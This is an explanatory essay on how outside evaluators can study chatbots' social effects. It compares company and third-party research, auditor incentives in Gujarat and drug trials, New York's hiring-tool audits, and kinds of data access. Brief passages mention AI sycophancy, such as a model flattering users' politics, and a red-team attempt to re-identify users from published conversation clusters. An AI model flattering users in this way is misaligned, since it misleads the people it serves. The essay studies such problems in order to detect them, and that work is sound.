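All three studies depend on how Claude interprets a question. Anthropic found that a poorly phrased question could lead Claude to put conversations into categories that misrepresented them, and that such mistakes were hard to catch because no one could read the conversations. Its researchers deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat and then ran them once on real data.

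The Stanford team's trials show how little this could establish. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels matched only 56% of the time at first, so the researchers made the wording more precise until the model got all ten right. Because they had adjusted the questions to fit those ten conversations, a perfect score was bound to come eventually. A perfect score on ten new conversations would not have proved much either, since a model that is right three times in four has about a one in eighteen chance of getting all ten right.

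They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied. For this they used normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread across the options:

*normalised entropy = H / log K*

Here *H* is the entropy of the answers and *K* is the number of options. The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if each label is equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75. The score is a good way to find a question that never distinguishes between conversations, but it cannot detect wrong answers, since a model that picked its labels at random would score close to 1.

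Then the teams moved from WildChat to Claude conversations, which involve more practical work and less creative writing. Some questions that had worked well in the trials now produced misleading categories. Anthropic doesn't list these questions, but a hypothetical example is one about the user's mood, which might suit WildChat's many stories and role-plays but force Claude to assign a mood to a request to fix a spreadsheet.

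Claude will nearly always find something if a question requires it to. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of asking about users' attitudes to running. Someone who wants book recommendations might be put in a cluster of people who dislike running, on the grounds that they seem to prefer sitting down. Similarly, if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", ordinary conversations will fill clusters that describe problems.

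The system's instructions add to this by telling Claude to prefer descriptions that state harmful behaviour clearly. A correct answer given without hedging may be described as "overconfidence", and agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends using questions with fixed options for that, and reading the cluster descriptions to get a sense of what each option contains.

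The advice is sound, though it is also convenient for a company whose product might look bad in the clusters. Poor wording can just as easily make a company look good. Shao and colleagues found that the human led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. But they defined this option for Claude as the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task", which could describe almost any conversation with a chatbot. The differences between tasks are more informative than the total. Claude worked largely on its own in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations, compared with 4.9% of those about personal medical questions.

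Published accuracy figures don't help much with any of this. When Anthropic first checked the system by hand, roughly 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster, but that check covered only the topics of conversations. Anthropic did not validate the system's answers to questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt, which are the subject of the Oxford study.

### An attempt to identify users

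Because the results would be public, Anthropic also wanted to know whether they could expose anyone. It gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, whose researchers had two weeks to try to identify users. The lab had $1,000 of Claude credits and could ask for more.

Anthropic had written down in advance what would count as a failure. It imagined a competent, determined attacker with the published data, full knowledge of the method, the most capable AI models, and any information available to the public. The attacker succeeds by linking a named person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about someone identifiable, or doing the same for a small group or an organisation, so narrowing a cluster down to one person isn't necessary. Identifying twenty people who had asked about ending a relationship would be much more serious than identifying twenty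 who like swimming, which would be a minor matter.

The Imperial researchers failed to identify anyone and found no breach of these rules. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because its description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the project had many unrelated users and none of them could be identified. The company still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change how Claude writes the descriptions.

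This is fairly strong evidence that the data published in August are safe, although two weeks of work by one team cannot rule out a cleverer attack. It is weaker evidence that different kinds of future studies would be safe. Each team in the pilot had its own random sample, which makes it hard to combine results about the same person. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the risks if it supported research that followed people over time. An evaluator would need such research to learn whether a lonely user was becoming more dependent on Claude.

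### A trial and platform data on the same question

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed people over time to study how talking to ChatGPT affects loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence. The people in their experiment consented to this.

The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 who started finished. They randomly assigned each participant to use text chat, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Each of the nine resulting groups had about 109 people who finished.

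The second was an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode and received 4,076 survey replies.

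The two methods gave different impressions of voice chat. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people who want emotional conversation choose voice. However many users a company watches, it can't tell whether this is the reason or whether a human-sounding voice makes people more emotional, because the users chose between voice and text themselves.

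In the data on ordinary use, most heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. The trial would probably have missed this pattern. Its participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. A trial of this kind provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

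The trial could measure participants' lives outside the chat. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. This result made headlines, but it is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the type of chat and not the amount. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, and a bad month could also make someone both lonelier and keener to talk.

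Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely after four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because the study had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

Even the comparison of voice and text is weaker than it looks. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users when the researchers adjusted for time spent. But the voice itself affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users averaged 6.16. Adjusting for time therefore compares a typical engaging-voice user, at about six minutes a day, with a text user who was keener than most, which undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. The differences in loneliness were also tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Finally, most people who started the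 study did not finish, and those who found the chats upsetting or dull may have been more likely to leave.

OpenAI set up special accounts and changed ChatGPT's personality for them, which an outside team could only have imitated. It also had an ethical reason to recruit volunteers instead of experimenting on its customers. Phang and colleagues wrote that users should agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, particularly one designed to detect harm. Consent also let the researchers analyse the participants' conversations closely.

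The partnership was closer than Anthropic's. Four OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, so neither is an outside evaluation. But the partners publicly registered the trial's main questions before it began, so they could not have quietly dropped the subject of loneliness if the engaging voice had made people lonelier. They also published the instructions for their classifiers, which other researchers can apply to donated conversations.

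### Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 election

Meta's project with academics is the longest test of this kind of arrangement. In 2020, the company agreed to let outside social scientists study Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential election. An independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sat in on 350 online meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. Wagner described what he saw in *Science* in 2023 and, at more length, in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

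The access was remarkable for social media research. The teams paid some users to stop using Facebook or Instagram, gave others a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one, and surveyed people repeatedly. The first four papers came out in July 2023. According to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, the main result was that changing the algorithm greatly affected what people saw and how much they engaged with it, but did not shift their political attitudes.

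To protect their independence, the academics took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the study. They controlled the research design, had the final say on how to interpret the results, and had their own press team. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the findings until shortly before publication. Wagner concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy. But because the academics had "independence by permission", he also concluded that other companies and universities shouldn't copy the arrangement.

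Meta could refuse the academics' requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let them invent new features to see whether those would reduce polarisation. They never had the raw data. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but they couldn't explore the records on their own computers as they normally would.

Outside researchers who don't know what data a company has can't ask precise questions about it. The academics on one paper asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have that data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used some network data after all, because another team on the project was using a different kind. This may have been a simple misunderstanding, but former employees had told Wagner that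 Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments before the other papers, and they had told Wagner that the experiments were the least likely to find large effects. This order had an innocent reason too, since experiments are quicker to analyse. The first headlines were mostly favourable to Facebook. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the studies added to evidence that its platforms' features alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought Clegg was claiming more than the papers had found, and the journal Science also objected, but the contract protected only what the academics published and did not restrict what Meta said about it.

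The first papers also took three years, and the platforms had changed by then. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger admires the project's craftsmanship but argues that social media platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat such studies. AI products change at least as quickly.

The paper on feeds found that people with the time-ordered feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the usual algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, after the election, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation seen by people with the usual algorithm. Readers could therefore have concluded that Facebook's normal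 algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the study had partly measured an emergency version.

The feed study's researchers replied and stood by their work. Their comparison still fairly describes the two feeds in those months, and Bagchi and colleagues mainly objected to what readers would infer about other times. The same risk applies to any study of a chatbot that a company updates while researchers are collecting data. If Anthropic had changed how Claude responds to distress halfway through the Oxford sample, for instance, the results would describe a mixture of two products, and the team would have to rely on Anthropic to tell them about the change.

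### A dataset with half the users missing

Meta had drawn its academic partners from people connected with Social Science One, a body that scholars set up in 2018 to arrange access to Facebook's data. Through Social Science One, Facebook had given researchers a huge dataset on how people viewed and shared links, with random noise added to protect privacy. In September 2021, the New York Times reported that the company had apologised to the researchers for an error in the data, which left out the roughly half of Facebook's US users whose political leaning was not clear from their activity.

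Facebook's data left out users without an obvious political leaning, a damaging gap for researchers who were using it to study misinformation. The remaining users probably share more political links than everyone else, so a researcher could easily have overestimated how much of Facebook was political. Some researchers had spent many months on work that they then had to check or redo. Nobody has shown that Facebook did this on purpose, and an honest mistake would have caused the same damage.

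The dataset left out half the country. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the error only after Facebook published a separate report on its most widely viewed content and the numbers did not match. The researchers could not have found it by examining the dataset more carefully, because every row in it could still be accurate.

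## How the evaluator's interests affect what is found and reported

An honest mistake, like the gap in Facebook's dataset, can make a product look better or worse than it is, but an evaluator with something to gain is likely to err in its own favor. It may also avoid a question or keep the answer private. Researchers have only begun to measure these effects in AI, and they have much better evidence from pollution audits and drug trials.

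### What developers report about their own models

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers publish about their own models with what others publish about them. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, such as papers and leaderboards, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored these sources on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation of the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result properly.

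First-party release reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers calculated the averages. A release report got a zero for every topic it left out, and the average report left out about two thirds of them. A third-party evaluation was included because it covered at least one of the topics, so it was unlikely to score zero. Judging from the researchers' tables, release reports averaged about 1.7 on the topics they did cover. That is still well below 2.64, but it means about half of the gap comes from topics the release reports left out.

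Reuel and colleagues probably also widened the gap by accepting only peer-reviewed outside papers, since reviewers usually ask for details of the method. A hasty university blog post might have lowered the third-party average, but the sample excluded such posts.

The scores measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, so a badly designed test can get a 3 if its makers describe it well. Reuel and colleagues also covered only properties of the model itself. They left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how the model is deployed. A developer could therefore get full marks on all seven topics without knowing whether its model had helped or harmed users.

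On some topics, developers now report less than they used to. Reporting on environmental cost scored an average of 2.25 for the four models in the study that were released in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in detail for early language models such as Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. The trend in the quarterly averages for bias is less clear, because they were low from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the last quarter. Different companies release models in different quarters, so comparisons within one company are better evidence of a decline.

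The researchers interviewed ten people to find out why. One company employee said bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Others gave more innocent reasons, such as staff shortages or the difficulty of measuring bias without knowing how people will use a model. That difficulty can't easily explain the decline in environmental reporting, since some of the same companies had managed such reporting before.

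Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are. Three of the ten people worked for universities or a civil society group, so they were not explaining an employer's commercial decisions. The interview guide also called for showing people the charts of declining reports before asking for the reason, and most people will offer an explanation for a chart they are shown, whether or not they know the real one.

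Commercial interest can also lead companies to report more. Sensitive content was the most consistently reported topic, and interviewees said companies pay attention to toxic output because it can damage their reputation. By the same reasoning, the maker of the homework tutor would test more thoroughly for swearing, which a parent could screenshot, than for whether pupils were learning algebra.

The profit motive doesn't fully explain sparse reporting, because organisations without shareholders may also tell the public very little about their own models. Release reports from non-profit developers averaged 0.56, the same as those from industry. One interviewee suggested that non-profits have less money for evaluation. Academic developers did somewhat better at 0.77 and government developers did worse at 0.36, but these groups are small.

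Outsiders can't fill all of these gaps, because some facts are available only to the developer. Only 8% of release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, and the study found no third-party evaluations of them. An academic can test a model for bias by sending it questions, but can't work out how many people labelled the training data, where they lived or what they earned. Environmental impact is also partly hidden. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't give the zip code of a data centre, although the location affects how much power it uses.

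### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Reuel and colleagues found a difference between developers and outsiders, but they could not randomly assign evaluators to models, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of it. The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

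Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, but the rules looked strict in other ways. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

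Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, or $480, for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new arrangement, assigned each of these an auditor by lottery, and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and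 the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also back-checked some factories under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in the air, and had placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. A reading just under the limit is convenient because it passes without looking suspiciously low. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

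The reform cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and under the new one the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. So the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms, and stricter vetting of auditors might have achieved little.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. When the researchers capped a few extreme readings, the average reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

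The pattern makes sense because the regulator often threatened to close factories, or cut off their electricity, when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small violations. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit. If the regulator had ignored the reports, making them more accurate might not have reduced pollution.

Some auditors still misreported results after the reform. At the reformed factories, they put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this is only a before-and-after comparison. The researchers think the parts depended on one another, because an auditor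 could have kept the higher fee and still taken a bribe if there were no back-checks, and auditors known to be lenient would still have won more clients without the lottery.

### From factory chimneys to chatbots

Audited firms hired their own auditors in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, and the EU's audit rules for large online platforms also have platforms hire their own. The incentive the researchers found in Gujarat would also apply to evaluators of AI, whatever they measure.

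The lottery and the central pool would be fairly easy to copy. Tutoring companies could pay into a fund, and an exam regulator could draw an evaluator for each company by lot. Evaluators chosen this way might lack expertise, since they need time to learn how a product works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors face this problem, such as accounting. The teams that worked with Anthropic's data spent months on a single study, so changing evaluators every year could waste a lot of effort.

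The back-checks would be harder to copy for an AI tutor. Gujarat's particle limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams using the same equipment should get similar readings. But no law defines how much a pupil may rely on a tutor before it counts as dependence. One honest evaluator might count how often the pupil asks for the answer, and another might test what the pupil can do without the tutor. If they disagreed, a bonus for matching the second evaluator would reward conformity, and both might settle on whichever measure was easiest to reproduce. The company could also update the tutor between the two visits.

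How much an evaluator's bias matters depends partly on how easily others can check the findings. A second team could easily recount the tutor's replies that contain a final answer, or give the same pupils another unaided algebra test. It would have more trouble checking a finding that the tutor had made pupils lonelier. Vague measures also give a biased evaluator more freedom. An auditor in Gujarat had to invent a number to please a client, and a back-check could expose it. An AI evaluator could choose whichever of two reasonable definitions made the product look better, without reporting any inaccurate figures.

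### Drug trials that pass the usual checks

Drug research shows how results can favour a sponsor without any obvious fault in the method. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published the review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

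Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 in 100 company-sponsored studies would. Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and did better on blinding, which means preventing patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug. However, their conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies.

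The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks could not explain. One possible source is the choice of question. A company can run a flawless trial but compare its drug with a weak competitor, or measure only the outcome on which the drug does best. Similarly, the makers of the homework tutor could randomise pupils perfectly, and so pass an audit of the randomisation, but compare the tutor with no help when parents want to know whether it works better than a textbook.

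Some of the difference may have an innocent cause. A company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug that did badly in early tests, so its trials may include more drugs that work. Nobody assigned the sponsors at random, and the reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They found only four papers on harmful side effects, with uncertainty so wide that sponsored studies could have been much more or much less likely to report favourable results. This limits the review's relevance to AI, where many of the disputed questions are about harm.

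More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with a public full protocol were no less favourable than the rest. These figures are high partly because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works. But they suggest that a company that publishes its research plan may still get the answer it hoped for, because it also chose what to test.

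### Hiring tools in New York

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen people for hiring or promotion. Under the rules in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers must make sure an independent auditor has checked such a tool for bias before they use it. They must also publish the results and tell candidates that they are using the tool. As in Gujarat, the audited party arranges the audit.

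The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each race and sex:

*impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most selected group*

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool, though it could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The auditor decides much of the rest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't settle how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret it. An audit may even leave out data from particular periods if it discloses this.

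Few of these audits seem to reach the public. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the other employers may not use software that the law covers, so they didn't necessarily break it. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer had no such tool, decided that its tool didn't count, or ignored the law.

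This also makes the published audits a poor guide to hiring software in general. An employer whose tool strongly favours men has more reason than others to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. Even if all 18 reports were accurate, their average ratio could be much better than the city's.

In December 2025, the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an assessment of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The assessment covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals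 increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city has promised to adopt most of his recommendations.

The department had received only two complaints in those two years. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants were often unaware that employers used AI, and the department had trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose it. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that few people had reason to complain.

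Gujarat's factories mostly submitted their audits, but many of the readings were false. The evidence from New York is mainly of missing audits and weak enforcement, so it doesn't show whether the auditors employers hired skewed their results. Finding out would require repeating the audits with the employers' data.

### Research that stayed inside Meta and OpenAI

A company that does its own research can also stop it when it dislikes the results. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by US school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies. The filings describe a 2020 study called Project Mercury, which Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filings, Meta cancelled further work, did not publish the findings, and internally blamed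 them on negative media coverage of the company. Some of its researchers thought the findings were valid, and one compared keeping quiet about them to the behaviour of tobacco companies.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He said it showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. The objection is reasonable, because people in such a study know they have quit and may report feeling better if they expect to. But Meta would have known about this weakness before it started, and it could have published the result along with the objection. The school districts, for their part, want damages from Meta and chose which internal messages to quote.

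Meta did take part in a similar study that was published. During its 2020 election project with academics, some users agreed to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Allcott and colleagues reported the emotional effects in a 2025 working paper. Compared with people who left for only one week, those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram by 0.04. These effects are small but in the same direction as those in the study that Meta cancelled. The academics had a contract protecting their right to publish, which Meta's own researchers lacked. This is the most obvious explanation for why one study was published and the other cancelled, but two studies can't prove it.

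In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote the company's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, had left in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI.

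OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research since hiring a chief economist, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was the one putting the technology into the world. That may be a sensible policy for a company, but it would also give managers a respectable reason to delay a paper on job losses until they had a solution to announce with it.

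Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute, because a project that managers discourage early may never produce a paper to leak. OpenAI's large studies since then mostly describe how people and organisations use its products. This is consistent with Cunningham's complaint, but usage data are poorly suited to measuring job losses, so the company's economists might have made the same choice without any pressure.

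### Unwelcome findings, and the interests of outsiders

Companies sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. For example, OpenAI published figures on suicidal planning, and Anthropic reported that users tended to prefer the conversations most likely to distort their beliefs or decisions. Anthropic also signed contracts that let outside teams publish results it might dislike.

It is hard to infer from the findings companies publish how much they hold back. Gujarat's auditors also reported some bad news, putting 7% of particle readings over the limit, but nobody could have worked out from that figure that the true share was about 59%. Companies also choose when to publish. OpenAI released its figures on users in distress in the same post in which it announced that ChatGPT's replies to them had improved.

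Outside evaluators have their own interests, including getting attention for their work. In Reuel and colleagues' data, the models of Google, Alibaba and Anthropic had each received more than 100 third-party evaluations for sensitive content, while those of several smaller developers had one or none. More people will read a paper about Gemini than one about an AI tutor with 3,000 pupils, even if the tutor is worse. For similar reasons, an academic may find it easier to publish evidence that a chatbot harms people than evidence that it makes no difference.

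Evaluators' financial interests matter too. Some of Reuel's co-authors had worked on models or evaluations that the study covers, and one receives funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others. The researchers disclosed this and scored everything by the same procedure. Google's reports had the highest average score of any developer, at 1.30, but OpenAI's averaged 0.74 and Microsoft's 0.70, so the scores show no clear favour to the funders. In New York, several of the warnings about tougher enforcement come from law firms and consultancies that advise employers and get more work if employers are worried, though the warnings may well be right.

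Outsiders at least have different interests from one another, while a company's research staff all have the same employer. A consultancy that wants clients, a lawyer suing Meta and an academic hoping for a prominent publication are unlikely to exaggerate in the same direction every time, and each can gain by exposing another's mistake. Outsiders lose some of this advantage when they all depend on one company for their data.

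## Which access each kind of question requires

How much an evaluator depends on the company varies with the question. Anyone with an account can check whether an AI homework tutor gives answers away. To find out how many pupils ask for answers, an evaluator needs usage data that only the company has. To find out whether those pupils get worse at algebra, even the company needs evidence from outside its records, such as exam results.

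The table lists eight kinds of access, roughly from the least a company could give to the most.

| Access | What it can answer | What it can't answer | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary product | How does the app reply to a given message? | How many users get such replies, and what happens to them | The tester may breach the terms of service |
| Research accounts with legal protection | How often does a fault recur in thousands of test conversations? | How often real users meet the fault | Bad actors may pose as researchers |
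| Published totals | How many people use a feature, and for what? | Anything the company left out | The company may publish only flattering figures |
| Questions the company runs on its data | How common is a pattern in real conversations? | Whether the labels are right; life outside the app | The company controls the wording and the release |
| Records read inside a secure facility | What happened in particular conversations over several months? | What users did after closing the app | Strangers read intimate conversations |
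| Records linked to surveys by consent | Do heavier users become lonelier? | Whether the app caused it; what refusers are like | A leak would expose named people |
| Power to randomise a feature | Does the feature change users, on average? | Effects that take longer than the trial | The feature may harm participants |
| Internal studies and change logs | What does the company already know, and what did it change? | Questions that nobody at the company asked | Trade secrets may leak; staff may stop writing things down |

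A study also needs the right design, especially to measure effects on people who don't use the product. A company that turns on a new feature in randomly chosen schools can compare everyone in those schools with everyone in the others. If it chose individual pupils at random instead, it would learn little about the effects on their classmates.

Evaluators can learn a lot even from the ordinary product. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected user-written descriptions of 5,761,412 Character.AI chatbots and public counts of the messages exchanged with each one. The most popular chatbots typically had about 29 million exchanges, compared with about 800 for a random sample, so an evaluator could use these counts to decide which chatbots to test first. They also read 2,468 of the descriptions and found that many set up either a long fantasy story or a romance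 with a powerful male character.

But a description shows only how its creator wanted the chatbot to behave. The researchers saw none of the conversations people had with the chatbots. A company can also withdraw this kind of access at any time, and Character.AI has since discontinued the public index the researchers started from.

### Model weights and usage data

Much of the debate about access concerns the model itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs and study its outputs. White-box access lets auditors examine and alter the model's inner workings, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access gives them some of this internal information. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including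 its training data, documentation and internal test results.

One argument for white-box access is that nobody can try every possible input, so a dangerous failure may never come up in testing. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. She can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

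Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only send it messages can show that it didn't do this in those conversations. If she can also examine its internal workings and finds no trace of whether the user is liberal or conservative, she has much better evidence that it doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

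*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, partly because it shows the auditor how the system behaves, and discusses when an audit needs more. An evaluator studying effects on people will usually need more information about the users before she needs the model's weights. The weights can help show what a model could do, but whether a user becomes lonelier also depends on how long they talk to it and what they would otherwise be doing. The two trials with students, for example, had different results although both used GPT-4o.

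Casper and colleagues list information about deployment as helpful for assessing societal impacts, but policymakers have focused more on the model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice agree to give qualified external evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations and to versions with the fewest safety measures. This access helps evaluators find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but it wouldn't help them find a user who has stopped seeing her friends.

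The weights could become useful once a trial has found that an app harms people and the developer wants to know why. They also carry different risks from usage data, because stolen conversations would expose the people who wrote them, while the theft of weights would mainly hurt the company and anyone criminals then used the model against.

Conversations have commercial value too. Nicholas describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an open model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The researchers estimated that it reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance, with training that cost $300. Companies therefore have good reason to worry about trade secrets when researchers ask for chat logs, even if some also use that worry as an excuse.

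Some of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues propose for weights would also suit conversations. Auditors could work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Or the company could give them a mock dataset for developing their analysis, then run the finished analysis on the real one. Anthropic's partners did something similar when they tested their questions on WildChat.

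### Does a companion app's memory make people lonelier?

Suppose a companion app with two million adult users adds a memory feature that stores what users tell it and brings it up later. It might ask how a job interview went, for example. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes how several chatbots already build profiles of their users this way. The feature might make people lonelier if the app became such good company that they stopped calling their friends. It might also make them less lonely, for instance by asking whether they had called their sister back.

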